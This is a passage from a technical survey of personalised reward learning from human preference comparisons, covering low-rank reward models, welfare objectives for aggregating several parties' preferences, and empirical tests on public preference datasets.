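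Noisy choices require more from each user. For $N$ users who compare items in the same subspace, the bound on the squared error of its metric is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{k^2/N+k}{m}} .$$

With unlimited users, this is still $\sqrt{k/m}$. Combining the subspace metrics in the second step can also amplify their errors, especially if the subspaces barely cover some entries of $M$.

The simulations are more encouraging than this bound. In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues generated items with 10 features in 80 one-dimensional subspaces, and at least 55 subspaces are necessary. The error fell as they added users or comparisons, and two noisy comparisons per user were enough for good results. In a second experiment, with 60 users per subspace and four comparisons per user, the estimates became useful once the number of subspaces exceeded $d(d+1)/2$. With 80 subspaces, this design uses 19,200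 comparisons to estimate a matrix with 55 free entries. The method still worked when items lay slightly outside their subspaces, but not when they lay far outside.

### Two comparisons for a linear basis

For linear rewards, we can learn the span of $B$ without estimating any individual. The argument assumes that feature differences are Gaussian, uncorrelated and of variance 1, and that the choice of pairs does not depend on the user. Let $s$ be 1 if the user chooses the first response and −1 otherwise, so that $s\Delta$ points from the rejected response to the chosen one. Its average for user $u$ is

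$$\mathbb E[s\Delta\mid u]=c_u\theta_u,\qquad c_u=2\,\mathbb E\big[\psi(\Delta\cdot\theta_u)\big]>0,$$

where $\psi$ is the curvature of the logistic loss. The choice depends on $\Delta$ only through $\Delta\cdot\theta_u$. The parts of a Gaussian vector perpendicular to $\theta_u$ are independent of this number, so they average to zero.

Now take two independent comparisons by the same user, multiply them and average over users:

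$$\mathbb E\big[s_1s_2\,\Delta_1\Delta_2^{\top}\big]=\mathbb E\big[c_u^2\,\theta_u\theta_u^{\top}\big]=B\;\mathbb E\big[c_u^2\,w_uw_u^{\top}\big]\,B^{\top}.$$

If the users' weights span all $r$ factors, the matrix in the middle is invertible, and the range of the whole matrix is the span of $B$. With enough users, we can estimate the whole matrix and use its top $r$ eigenvectors to estimate that span.

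The product is useful because it doesn't depend on the direction of a user's taste. Users who like caution tend to choose the more cautious response both times, and users who dislike it tend to reject it both times. Both groups therefore add to the matrix, even though their opposite tastes can cancel out in pooled win rates.

The argument doesn't require the logistic curve either. Any curve on which a larger reward difference makes a choice more likely gives a positive $c_u$, and differences in users' consistency change only its size. The middle matrix also shows roughly how tastes vary across the population, which could help set a prior for new users. However, it gives less weight to users with strong preferences than their rewards alone would.

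*Subspace Recovery from Heterogeneous Data with Non-isotropic Noise* (Duchi, Feldman and colleagues, 2022) analyses the averaging step. In its setting, each user supplies at least two noisy copies of a personal vector, and all the personal vectors lie in a common subspace. Its theorems concern noisy vectors and numerical outcomes, so their application to choices has to be derived, using the fact that $s\Delta$ is a noisy copy of $c_u\theta_u$. *Joint Dimensionality Reduction for Two Feature Vectors* (2016) gives a similar result for recovering two subspaces from pairs of independent Gaussian vectors when the outcome depends on them through an unknown function.

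The same method fails with one comparison per user. Since $s^2$ is always 1, the outer product of $s\Delta$ with itself is $\Delta\Delta^{\top}$, which contains no information about the user. The square of a numerical outcome does contain information, because it tends to be larger when $\Delta$ is aligned with the user's reward. *Sample-Efficient Personalization* (2022) uses this in its estimator.

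### How many users this takes

If $\omega$ is the largest angle between the true and estimated subspaces, Duchi and colleagues show that, with probability at least $1-q$,

$$\sin\omega\;\le\;c\left(\frac{\eta\,\sigma_1}{\sigma_r^2\sqrt m}+\frac{\eta^2}{\sigma_r^2\,m}\right)\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/q)}{N}} .$$

Here $\eta$ measures the noise, and $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_r^2$ are the largest and $r$-th largest eigenvalues of the average of $c_u^2\theta_u\theta_u^{\top}$. Suppose there are 1,000 features and five factors, users' weights have length 1 and spread evenly over the factors, and $\eta$ is 1. If we ignore constants and the logarithm, bringing $\sin^2\omega$ down to 0.1 takes:

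| Comparisons per user | Users | Total comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 million | 6.8 million |
| 10 | 215,000 | 2.2 million |
| 50 | 18,000 | 0.9 million |

Two comparisons per user are therefore enough in principle, but in practice this approach requires many comparisons in total. As with the joint fit, a fixed total number of comparisons gives a better estimate when fewer people each answer more questions. Unlike the joint fit's bound on the angle, the moment method's bound goes to zero as users are added, even if each answers only twice, because the method never estimates individual weights.

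Skipping the individual fits can also help when there is more data per user. *Estimation of Models with Limited Data by Leveraging Shared Structure* (2023) compares a moment estimator with a method that first fits each user by least squares. In simulations with numerical outcomes, 50 features and five factors, the two methods performed about equally well with 10 observations per user. With 50 observations per user, the least-squares method did worse, probably because the separate fits became unstable.

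The Gaussian assumption is a more serious limitation. We can correct for correlated features by multiplying the matrix on both sides by the inverse of the features' covariance matrix, but other departures from the assumption can bias the result. Suppose two independent feature differences are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a user's reward coefficients are 2 and 1. The average of $s\Delta$ is then $(0.68, 0.22)$, so the first feature seems 3.1 times as important as the second instead of twice. If all users had this reward, the method would converge to the wrong direction even with unlimited data. The features that language models produce may not be close to Gaussian.

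### Arbitrary users and random questions

The two results differ mainly in how they treat the relation between users and questions. Wang and colleagues' theorem allows any combination of ideal points, so a wrong metric can be made to fit by choosing each user's alternative ideal point based on which items that user compared.

In the example of response lengths, suppose the true metric is $M=1$ and the average ideal length is 2.5. The metric $M'=2$ fits every answer if each user's ideal lies halfway between the true ideal and the midpoint of the two lengths compared. Under $M'$, users who compared lengths 1 and 2 would have an average ideal of 2, and those who compared 2 and 4 would have an average of 2.75. If we had assigned the questions at random, two large groups would be very unlikely to differ so much, so we could reject $M'$.

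If users report exact distance differences and questions are assigned to them at random, one question per user can be enough to identify the metric. The average answer to each question is linear in $M$ and the average $v_u$, so $D+d$ suitable questions determine both. This argument uses information about the population that the theorem leaves out, so the two results are consistent. The argument doesn't extend directly to choices, because the average choice is not linear in the distance differences.

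Developers can assign comparisons to users at random, but many datasets were not collected this way. If users write their own prompts, programmers will mostly compare answers about code, and their tastes may differ from those of people who ask for poems. A difference in preferences between the two kinds of prompt can then come from the prompts or from the people who wrote them.

Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues (2023) study a case between these two in *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task*. They draw users at random from a population but allow each user's examples to come from any distribution, even one that depends on the user's tastes. Each user sorts examples into two classes, without mistakes, by applying a personal linear rule with a threshold to $r$ shared factors. The minimum number of examples per user is then exactly $r+2$. With $r+1$, some personal rule fits the labels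 under almost any choice of factors, so the labels give no information about which factors are right. With $r+2$, there are sets of labels that no personal rule fits under a given choice of factors, and the algorithm picks the factors that leave the fewest users without a fitting rule. Comparisons need no threshold, so their minimum would be $r+1$, which matches the earlier count of equations.

These few examples are still not enough to learn any individual's rule accurately, and the guarantee requires a number of users that grows exponentially with the number of factors. With 1,000 features, five factors and an error of 0.1, that number is about 86 trillion, ignoring constants. The method also relies on users never making mistakes. When no choice of factors explains every answer, Aliakbarpour and colleagues' guarantee of a good representation needs on the order of $r\log(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$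 examples per user for an error of $\varepsilon$, which is enough to learn the individual rules as well.

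## From estimated rewards to one policy for several parties

Many systems have to serve all their users with the same policy, even when those users disagree. Zhong and colleagues study how to choose such a policy from comparisons labelled by party (an individual or a group).

The labels are a demanding requirement. If a group's members disagree, one reward for the group has the same defects as one reward for everybody. Someone also has to decide who counts as a party. Zhong and colleagues give all parties equal weight, so splitting one group into two doubles its influence on an average.

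### Three objectives

Let $V_u(\pi)$ be the expected reward that policy $\pi$ gives party $u$, averaged over prompts. Zhong and colleagues consider three ways of combining these values:

$$J_{\text{util}}=\frac1N\sum_{u=1}^N V_u,\qquad J_{\text{Nash}}=\Big(\prod_{u=1}^N V_u\Big)^{1/N},\qquad J_{\text{egal}}=\min_u V_u .$$

The utilitarian objective is the parties' average value, and the egalitarian objective is the value for the worst-off party. The Nash objective is the geometric mean, which penalises inequality. Values of 1 and 9 average 5, but their geometric mean is 3. The geometric mean only makes sense for positive values, so Zhong and colleagues add a constant $C_0$ to every reward.

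Their main simulation shows how far the objectives can diverge. It has three prompts and 24 parties in three clusters of eight. For each prompt, one response suits each cluster, and a fourth is a compromise that is moderately good for everyone. If we ignore small differences within clusters, some of the possible policies have these values:

| Policy | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
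|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cluster 1's favourite | 11.83 | 8.08 | 7.92 | 9.28 | 9.11 | 7.92 |
| Favourites of clusters 1, 2, 3 in turn | 9.33 | 9.25 | 9.08 | 9.22 | 9.22 | 9.08 |
| Favourites of clusters 2, 1, 3 in turn | 9.25 | 9.17 | 9.17 | 9.19 | 9.19 | 9.17 |
| Always the compromise | 9.25 | 9.25 | 9.00 | 9.17 | 9.17 | 9.00 |

The utilitarian objective selects the policy in the first row, the Nash objective the second and the egalitarian objective the third. None of them selects the compromise, because a policy can make up for a poor response to one prompt with a good response to another.

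Park and colleagues combine the parties' rewards for each response before averaging over prompts. Their rule is

$$\frac1\alpha\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_{u=1}^N e^{\alpha\,r_u(x,y)}\Big),$$

which approaches the average reward as $\alpha\to0$ and the lowest reward as $\alpha\to-\infty$. In the simulation, the lowest-reward version would choose the compromise for every prompt. This seems fairer if each person sees only a few responses, since a user who gets one bad answer gains nothing from good answers to questions that other people ask.

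### Choosing a policy cautiously

Zhong and colleagues estimate all the parties' rewards with the joint fit described earlier. For each party, they then form a confidence set of parameter vectors $\theta$ that satisfy

$$\|\theta-\hat\theta_u\|_{\Sigma_u}\le\Gamma,\qquad \|\theta-\hat\theta_u\|_{\Sigma_u}^2=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\big(\Delta_{ui}\cdot(\theta-\hat\theta_u)\big)^2 .$$

Each party's set therefore contains every reward whose differences on that party's compared pairs are close to the estimated differences. For each policy, the algorithm finds the lowest welfare that any rewards in these sets would give, and it picks the policy for which this lowest welfare is highest.

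Let $\bar\phi_\pi$ be the average feature vector of a policy's responses. If we ignore a separate limit on the length of $\theta$, the lowest plausible value for party $u$ is

$$C_0+\bar\phi_\pi\cdot\hat\theta_u-\Gamma\,\|\bar\phi_\pi\|_{\Sigma_u^{-1}} .$$

The last term penalizes uncertainty. It is large if the features of the policy's responses differ from zero in directions that hardly varied among the compared pairs.

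Suppose, for example, that response A has features (1, 0), response B has features (0, 1) and $C_0=3$. The compared pairs have a variance of 1 in the first feature but only 0.01 in the second. With $\Gamma=0.1$, the penalty is 0.1 for A and $0.1/\sqrt{0.01}=1$ for B:

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Party 1, estimate | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Party 1, lowest plausible value | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Party 2, estimate | 4.0 | 4.1 |
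| Party 2, lowest plausible value | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| Geometric mean of the estimates | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Geometric mean of the lowest values | 3.9 | 3.3 |

Someone who trusts the estimates would choose B under all three objectives, but the cautious method chooses A. If the estimates are right, choosing A lowers Nash welfare by 0.3 compared with B.

This drawback is worth accepting because a language model can choose among a great many responses. Suppose 100 poorly covered responses are all worth 3.5, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest of these estimates will be about 4.75 on average, so a developer who picks the response with the highest estimate will usually choose one of them over A, which is worth 4.

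We can also see what the method guarantees. Let $\hat J(\pi)$ be a policy's worst-case welfare, $\hat\pi$ the policy that maximises it, and $\pi^*$ the truly best policy. If the confidence sets contain the true rewards, then

$$J(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat J(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat J(\pi^*),$$

so the loss $J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)$ is at most $J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)$. It depends only on how uncertain we are about the best policy, not about the many policies that might look good by mistake. In the example, this bound is 0.2 if A is best and 2 if B is best. The actual loss is smaller: zero in the first case, because the method picks A, and at most about 1.4 in the second.

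This argument fails if the true reward is outside the confidence set. Zhong and colleagues assume that rewards are linear in fixed features. If people dislike factual errors and the features do not represent those errors, the method may assign high confidence to a response that everyone would reject. The radius $\Gamma$ also contains a constant that the theory does not specify. In the simulation, the researchers could check candidate values against the true rewards, but a developer with real data cannot do this.

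### How the error bounds carry over

The estimation theorem assumes that users' weights span all $r$ factors in a balanced way, and that the compared pairs vary in every feature direction. This excludes features that describe only the prompt. If $m$ is much larger than $d+\log(N/q)$, then with probability at least $1-q$, every party satisfies

$$\|\hat\theta_u-\theta_u\|_{\Sigma_u}\;\le\;c\,\sqrt{\frac1m\Big(r^2+\frac{d\,r^2\log d}{N}+\log\frac Nq\Big)} .$$

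The right-hand side serves as the radius $\Gamma$. For all three objectives, the loss in welfare is then at most a constant times

$$C^*\sqrt{\frac1m\Big(r^2+\frac{d\,r^2\log d}{N}+\log\frac Nq\Big)},\qquad C^*=\max_u\|\bar\phi_{\pi^*}\|_{\Sigma_u^{-1}} .$$

With 1,000 features and five factors, the condition on $m$ requires thousands of comparisons per party. An individual will rarely provide that many, but a large group might. For 500 parties with 5,000 comparisons each, the square root is about 0.12, ignoring logarithms, compared with 0.45 for separate fits.

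However, there are usually far fewer stakeholder groups than users. With 10 parties, the main terms in the bracket add up to about 2,500, compared with $d=1{,}000$ for separate fits. The joint fit has the better guarantee only with more than about 26 parties, or about 180 if we include $\log d$. Sharing may still help when there are few parties, because the model has fewer unknowns, but this theorem does not show it.

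The coverage coefficient $C^*$ can also hide a dependence on the number of features. If no feature vector is longer than $L$, the variances of the feature differences add up to at most $4L^2$. If they are equal across 1,000 directions, each is at most $0.004L^2$. A policy whose average feature vector has length $L$ then has a $C^*$ of at least 16, which raises the figure of 0.12 to 1.9.

The Nash objective has a further constant, $(C_0+bL)/(C_0-bL)$, where $b$ is the largest allowed length of $\theta$. All values lie between $C_0-bL$ and $C_0+bL$, so an error in the parties' values can change the geometric mean by up to this constant times the error's average size. The constant is 5 when $C_0=3$ and $bL=2$.

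A small loss in welfare doesn't guarantee that every party is treated well. With 500 parties, doubling one party's value raises the geometric mean by only 0.14 per cent. Zhong and colleagues approximately bound the percentage by which any party's value could rise without making someone else worse off, but this bound is $N$ times their bound on the welfare loss.

In the simulation, with at least 150 comparisons per party, the average reward error was 0.40 for the joint fit and 0.62 for separate fits. With at least 3,000 comparisons per party, the errors fell to 0.12 for the joint fit and 0.23 for separate fits. Policies based on one pooled reward still lost welfare no matter how much data the researchers added. The simulated parties were built to have exactly three reward factors, so the simulation tests the method when its assumptions hold.

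Park and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for their rule, with main terms that match those of their bound for personalised policies and a constant that depends on $\alpha$. Both groups also prove lower bounds of the same order as the one for personalised policies, which again leaves a gap of about $\sqrt r$ for linear representations.

### Rewards without a common scale

Comparisons alone cannot show whether a party has strong preferences or just answers consistently. Zhong and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by assuming that all parties' answers have the same logistic noise. If that assumption is wrong, correcting it may change the chosen policy.

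Suppose response A gives party 1 a reward of 1 and party 2 a reward of −0.8 before we add $C_0$, while B gives both parties 0. The utilitarian objective selects A, and the egalitarian objective selects B. The Nash objective's choice depends on $C_0$. With $C_0=2$, it selects B, because A's geometric mean is 1.90 and B's is 2. With $C_0=10$, it selects A, because A's geometric mean is 10.06 and B's is 10. As $C_0$ grows, the Nash ranking approaches the ranking by average reward.

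The usual argument for the Nash objective is that its choice never changes when we multiply one party's values by a positive number, which is true only if we multiply the constant $C_0$ as well. Suppose party 2's answers were twice as consistent as we assumed, so that its preferences are only half as strong. Its reward for A becomes −0.4 while $C_0$ stays at 2. A's geometric mean rises to 2.19, and the Nash objective now selects A.

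Nash's bargaining solution, a version of the Nash objective that Zhong and colleagues also describe, multiplies the parties' gains over a fallback. It avoids the problem if the fallback is the value of some existing policy $\pi_0$. Each party's gain is then $V_u(\pi)-V_u(\pi_0)$, so the constants cancel, and changing one party's scale multiplies the welfare of all policies by the same number.

| Objective | Add a constant to one party's rewards | Rescale one party's rewards, with $C_0$ fixed |
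|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | No effect | Can change the choice |
| Nash with a fixed $C_0$ | Can change the choice | Can change the choice |
| Nash with gains over a fallback | No effect | No effect |
| Egalitarian | Can change the choice | Can change the choice |

The bargaining version only allows policies that make every party better off than the fallback, and such a policy may not exist. Zhong and colleagues' welfare bounds do not cover this version because they rely on $C_0$ to keep all values well above zero. Adding the same constant to everyone's rewards does not change which policy Park and colleagues' rule chooses, but adding $c$ to only one party's rewards multiplies that party's term in the sum by $e^{\alpha c}$, which can change the choice unless $\alpha=0$.

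### When the worst-off group is small

Under the egalitarian objective, the policy depends heavily on the estimated reward of the worst-off group, which may also have the least data. MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al.) fits a separate reward to each group. If a group supplies 1 per cent of 10,000 comparisons and the reward has 768 features, its 100 comparisons leave at least 668 directions undetermined.

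*SharedRep-RLHF* repeats one of the MaxMin-RLHF experiments with smaller and smaller minorities. The minority's score fell as its share of the data shrank, and it needed a share of about 20 per cent to score roughly as well as the majority. The paper instead proposes learning a shared basis from all groups, with each group's weights non-negative and summing to one. The policy then maximises the lowest group's estimated reward, minus penalties for uncertainty and for departing too far from the original language model.

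Its main theoretical claim is that, if the two methods choose different policies for group $u$, separate fitting loses at least

$$\rho_{\min}\,\xi_u-(\text{a term that shrinks with the total data})$$

more reward than the shared fit. Here $\rho_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest prompt. The number $\xi_u$ is a reward gap that some prompt must have between all its responses under every model in the class.

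The proof has two serious problems. First, the class includes the model in which $B=0$ and everyone is indifferent, so $\xi_u$ is zero and the theorem guarantees no advantage. Second, the shrinking term comes from an error bound that depends on the total number of comparisons but not on the number from the group itself. This bound cannot hold for a group with no data, because nothing would determine that group's weights. The proof gets the bound by treating the estimation error as the same vector for every group.

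A second theorem gives a number of comparisons that is enough to find the max-min policy. It relies on the claim that the worst-off group is the one whose ideal policy has the highest entropy, meaning the most varied responses. But adding 100 to all of that group's rewards could make it no longer the worst off without changing its ideal policy. The sample-size guarantee therefore has no sound basis for general rewards.

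The experimental results are more favourable but mixed. In one task, the model continued film reviews. The majority wanted short reviews, while the minority mainly wanted positive ones and also valued brevity. In the other task, the model solved school mathematics problems. Both groups valued correct answers, but the majority preferred brief solutions and the minority detailed, step-by-step ones. The table shows how often each method's responses beat those of a policy trained with the true rewards, as judged by the minority's scoring rule:

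| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, separate rewards | Reviews, shared basis | Mathematics, separate rewards | Mathematics, shared basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.4% | 25.3% | 19.9% | 29.7% |
| 5% | 25.2% | 26.0% | 4.9% | 25.3% |
| 10% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| 15% | – | – | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 31.5% | 31.7% | 22.8% |

The paper's headline gain of up to 20 per cent comes from mathematics with a 5 per cent minority, where the shared basis beat separate rewards by 20.4 percentage points. Lack of data alone cannot explain this gap, because separate rewards did much better when the minority's share was only 1 per cent. With minorities of 15 and 20 per cent, separate rewards beat the shared basis in mathematics. On reviews, the shared basis did better at every minority share, by 0.8 to 7.5 points.

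It is also unclear why the shared basis helped. There were only two groups, and the models had 2 factors for reviews and 16 for mathematics. Two factors can represent any two rewards, so the limit on factors did not restrict the model. The gains must have come from something else, such as how gradient training changes an extra layer that both groups share. An experiment with many groups and few factors would better test low-rank sharing.

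### Parties who misreport

The bounds assume honest answers, but a party that knows how the developer will use its comparisons may have reason to exaggerate. Suppose party 1 prefers A by 1 unit, while parties 2 and 3 each prefer B by 1 unit. The utilitarian objective selects B. If party 1 chooses A 95 per cent of the time instead of 73 per cent, its estimated preference triples and A wins.

Park and colleagues give an example in which one person outweighs any number of others. Everyone reports probabilities for two answers, and the rule takes the lowest probability reported for each answer, then rescales the two so that they sum to one. One person's true opinion is 60–40, and everyone else's is 20–80. Honest reports give 33–67. But if the first person reports roughly 87–13, the lowest probabilities are 0.20 and 0.13, and the result is the 60–40 that person wants.

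Park and colleagues propose charging each person for the effect of their report on others. The charge depends on how much farther the others' opinions are from the collective result than they would have been if the system had ignored that person. Honest reporting is then best for each person, whatever anyone else reports. The proof assumes that a person's dissatisfaction equals the charge plus the distance between their opinion and the result, under a known measure of distance. Annotators would also have to accept the charges, which Park and colleagues suggest a regulator or an AI company could impose.

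Zhong and colleagues report that *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows their own pessimistic method does not always make honesty the best strategy. The paper also analyses the trade-off between encouraging honest answers and maximising welfare. So although recording identities preserves information about disagreement, it does not stop parties from manipulating the result.

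### Preferences without a reward function

If preferences are circular, there may be no rewards to combine. In that case, Zhong and colleagues work directly with choice probabilities. For each pair of responses, they define party $u$'s margin as $2P_u(a\succ b)-1$, which runs from −1 to 1, and average it over the parties. A von Neumann winner is a probability distribution over responses that wins at least half the time, on average over parties, against any alternative. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, this distribution gives each response probability one third.

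With Bradley–Terry preferences, the von Neumann winner agrees with the utilitarian choice for one or two parties, but not always for more than two. If five parties split 60–40, as in the earlier example, A is the von Neumann winner even though B has the higher average reward. Choosing the von Neumann winner doesn't require a common reward scale, but parties that answer more consistently have larger margins and so more influence.

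The pessimistic version lowers the estimated margin for each pair by an amount that depends on the party with the fewest comparisons of that pair. For $S$ prompts with $A$ responses each, Zhong and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-q$, no alternative beats the learned policy by an average margin of more than

$$8A\,\log\Big(\frac{4NSA^2}{q}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{C}{m}},$$

where $C$ measures how well the data cover the pairs that matter. Even with two parties, one prompt, three equally sampled pairs and $q=0.05$, bringing this bound down to 0.1 takes about 9 million comparisons per party. In their simulation of such a case, the loss was already falling towards zero with between 400 and 4,000 comparisons from the smaller party.

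The simulation also showed why it is useful to record who made each comparison. Party 2 supplied twice as many comparisons as party 1, so pooling the data gave party 2 twice the influence and led to a different winner. Averaging within each party before combining the parties restored equal weights. But the method needs repeated comparisons from a fixed list of responses to each prompt, so, like the user-by-item reward matrix, it has difficulty with newly written text.

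## How the assumptions fare on real preference data

The bounds in the previous sections assume that rewards have low rank, users differ from one another, the compared pairs cover the relevant features, choices follow a logistic curve with a known scale, and each user's reward stays the same. Public datasets allow only partial tests of these assumptions, largely because most users supply few comparisons.

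### Comparisons per user in public data

| Data | Users | Comparisons per user |
|---|---|---|
| LM Arena, January 2024 | 90,000 | 2.7 on average |
| PRISM, training set of Bose and colleagues | 643 | 3.8 on average |
| PRISM, test set of Eldagla and colleagues | 1,029 | 15 (median) |
| Community Alignment, users with at least 50 pairs | 200 | 225 (median) |
| TL;DR summaries, workers with at least 50 pairs | 40 | about 4,000 on average |

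The first row comes from the vote counts that Aiyer and Shao cite. The two figures for PRISM differ because Bose and colleagues use roughly one comparison per conversation, while Eldagla and colleagues can form several pairs from a single turn. These pairs overlap, so picking the best of four responses gives three pairs but at most two bits of information.

According to the earlier approximation for new users, 5 comparisons in a five-factor model remove less than a fifth of the squared error and 20 remove less than half, even with a perfect basis and a good prior. LM Arena and PRISM therefore can't reveal much about any one person, but Community Alignment and TL;DR can for their most active participants only.

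The datasets also contain few comparisons for learning the basis. Bose and colleagues represent responses with 4,096 features, but their PRISM training set contains only about 2,470 comparisons and their larger TL;DR training set 3,000. At one equation per comparison, neither set could determine even one shared reward, which has 4,096 unknowns. Eldagla and colleagues trained on about 27,000 comparisons from Community Alignment, which by the same count could determine up to six factors. A model can still predict well with fewer comparisons than features if a few directions matter most, or if a penalty keeps it from using the others. The bounds for low-rank rewards do not explain this success, which depends on the features and the penalty.

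### Gains over one shared reward

Two groups of researchers have compared several methods on the same three datasets. The table gives the percentage of held-out choices that each method predicted, first for users in the training data and then for new users:

| Data | Experiment | One reward | PAL | LoRe | VRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM (human) | Bose and colleagues | 64.0 / 61.0 | 70.8 / 59.0 | 71.0 / 71.0 | – |
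| | Lee and colleagues | 60.0 / 60.2 | 60.8 / 60.8 | 60.4 / 59.7 | 62.1 / 61.6 |
| TL;DR (human) | Bose and colleagues | 63.2 / 64.3 | 64.4 / 63.8 | 66.2 / 66.7 | – |
| | Lee and colleagues | 61.5 / 60.4 | 61.7 / 60.6 | 62.3 / 61.0 | 63.3 / 62.4 |
| PersonalLLM (simulated) | Bose and colleagues | 86.3 / 86.4 | 85.0 / 86.5 | 94.3 / 93.3 | – |
| | Lee and colleagues | 90.3 / 90.5 | 88.8 / 89.3 | 89.4 / 88.6 | 95.6 / 95.1 |

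VRF, the method from Lee and colleagues, represents each user's preferences as a Gaussian distribution. The TL;DR rows use 150 comparisons per training user, and the PersonalLLM rows use the most varied of three simulated populations.

The largest gains are for simulated users. In PersonalLLM, a user's reward is a weighted average of the scores from ten reward models, so a low-rank model with ten factors can represent it exactly. In Bose and colleagues' version, each simulated user compares their favorite and least favorite responses and never makes a mistake, whereas real users compare responses that are closer in appeal, and their choices are noisier.

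LoRe's published gain of 10 points for new users on PRISM is surprising because those users supplied fewer than four comparisons on average, which can barely change an estimate of their weights. If the gain came from better shared factors instead, a single reward for all users should have achieved most of it too.

Eldagla and colleagues found a likely explanation in LoRe's released code. The code stored the chosen response as plain text but the rejected one as a list, so a model could pick the right answer by spotting the brackets and quotation marks around the rejected response. After they corrected this, held-out accuracy fell from about 98 to about 59 per cent, level with the pretrained reward model. They report that LoRe's developers, in private correspondence, also attributed the higher published figures to this bug. But the faulty code gave 98 per cent and the published figure is 71,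 so it is unclear how much the bug affected each entry in the table.

In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, which used a different language model, LoRe had no advantage on PRISM and gained less than a point on TL;DR. VRF's gains of 1.4 to 2.1 points on PRISM are more credible, but they may not come from learning about individuals. VRF's lead over PAL was largest, at 1.9 points, when each new user had given only one comparison. One comparison gives very little information about a person, so better shared factors probably account for most of that lead. The variant of VRF without its special loss function predicted 58.2 per cent of choices on PRISM, fewer than a single reward for all users did. Lee and colleagues tested five such variants, but none replaced a user's weights with the average user's, which would have isolated the effect of personalisation.

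The human evidence for PAL is also indirect. Chen and colleagues used TL;DR labels that came from a rule about length, but they also tested PAL on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of human choices between generated images. On 7,804 test choices that did not overlap with the earlier training data, PAL was 2 to 2.5 per cent more accurate than PickScore, which uses a single reward for everyone. However, PickScore fine-tunes a large image model, while PAL adds a small network to fixed features, so the comparison does not show how much the users' individual weights contributed.

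### Testing the individual part separately

Reward Basis Decomposition allows a more direct test because it splits each user's weights into a population term and a personal deviation. Eldagla and colleagues fitted it to Community Alignment with 1, 5, 8, 10 and 20 factors, then set all the deviations to zero. This changed held-out accuracy, which was about 67 per cent, by 0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 across fits. The method beat the pretrained reward model by 3 percentage points, but the whole gain came from the population term.

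Refitting with nine penalty strengths, including zero, in case the penalty on deviations had suppressed real differences, produced no gain at any strength. Restricting the analysis to the 141 users with at least 200 pairs, or to the 37 with at least 250, also produced no gain.

They also held back 60 users and learned only a deviation for each. The population term alone predicted 66.6 per cent of these users' choices:

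| Pairs from the new user | Accuracy with a personal deviation |
|---|---|
| 5 | 65.4% |
| 10 | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.1% |

The loss at 5 pairs is what one would expect from fitting noise, although it is no larger than its standard deviation across runs.

A null result could also mean that the method cannot detect personal tastes. To test for this, Eldagla and colleagues planted a preference in the PRISM data. They chose a direction in feature space, removed the existing differences along it and inserted new ones, so that half the users liked what the other half disliked. With 15 pairs per user, personal rewards predicted 88 per cent of choices and a single reward predicted 57 per cent.

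But the planted preference was easy to find. Even at the weaker of the two strengths tested, it was half as long as a typical feature difference. In 4,096 dimensions, that is about 32 times the size of a typical real difference along a random direction. The control shows that the method can find a strong, simple disagreement with little data. As Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge, it does not rule out weaker preferences or ones that the features encode differently.

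Accuracy is also an insensitive measure of personal taste. Suppose reward differences are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Someone who knew a user's reward exactly would still predict only 67.5 per cent of choices, because the user's answers are noisy. The table shows how well a perfect shared reward would do if personal tastes accounted for part of the variance:

| Share of variance due to personal tastes | Accuracy of a perfect shared reward | Largest possible gain |
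|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66.5% | 1 point |
| 20% | 65.5% | 2 points |
| 50% | 62.0% | 5.5 points |

Estimation error would offset part of any gain, so the Community Alignment results are good evidence against large personal differences that are linear in these features, but weak evidence against small ones. The null result on PRISM is even weaker evidence because PRISM has far fewer pairs per user. As with the earlier error bounds, a small average gain could also hide large gains for a few people.

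### Is the structure low-rank?

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) says recent work has observed low rank, meaning that a few dimensions capture the variety of preferences in a population. Most of that evidence is less direct than this description suggests. Guarantees such as those Freedman credits to Barreto and colleagues describe how the error depends on the number of raters and examples, but they do not establish that human preferences have low rank.

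On Community Alignment, accuracy was about the same with 1 factor as with 20. This is consistent with low rank, but equally consistent with personal differences that the method failed to detect. If the deviations predict nothing, we cannot use them to infer how many dimensions people differ in.

LoRe's results on the same data show that it overfits when factors are added without restraint. With one factor, it nearly matched the pretrained reward model. With more, its accuracy on the training data rose to 99.5 per cent while its accuracy on new choices fell to 61 per cent. This is expected from the earlier count, since eight factors for 200 users involve about 34,300 unknowns, more than the number of training comparisons.

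The features may also make people look more alike than they are. Eldagla and colleagues took eleven concepts, such as confidence and safety, and found the direction in feature space for each. The effective number of independent directions, calculated from the singular values, was only 3.5. For the five concepts related to quality, it was 1.5, and the directions for safety and values had a cosine of 0.98. Two users who cared about different quality concepts would have nearly the same reward vector. The features came from a model trained to predict one reward for everyone, and that training would do little to separate such concepts. A low rank in these features would therefore not show that people's tastes are simple.

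A better test would have a few hundred people each make several hundred comparisons, with pairs assigned at random. Researchers could then estimate each person's reward separately and see how many dimensions the estimates span beyond what noise would produce. Community Alignment's most active users made close to that many comparisons, but each compared far fewer pairs than there are features.

### How much users differ, and who is hard to predict

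The theory measures diversity by the smallest eigenvalue of the users' second-moment matrix. We can't infer this eigenvalue from the number of countries in a dataset, because people from different countries may want the same things from a chatbot. None of the experiments above reports it for human users, and estimating it would require a reliable basis.

Pooled statistics cannot replace per-user data because they can hide differences between users. On Community Alignment, the longer response (by word count) won 50.8 per cent of 66,540 comparisons. This figure could come from users who ignore length or from an even mix of users who prefer long and short responses.

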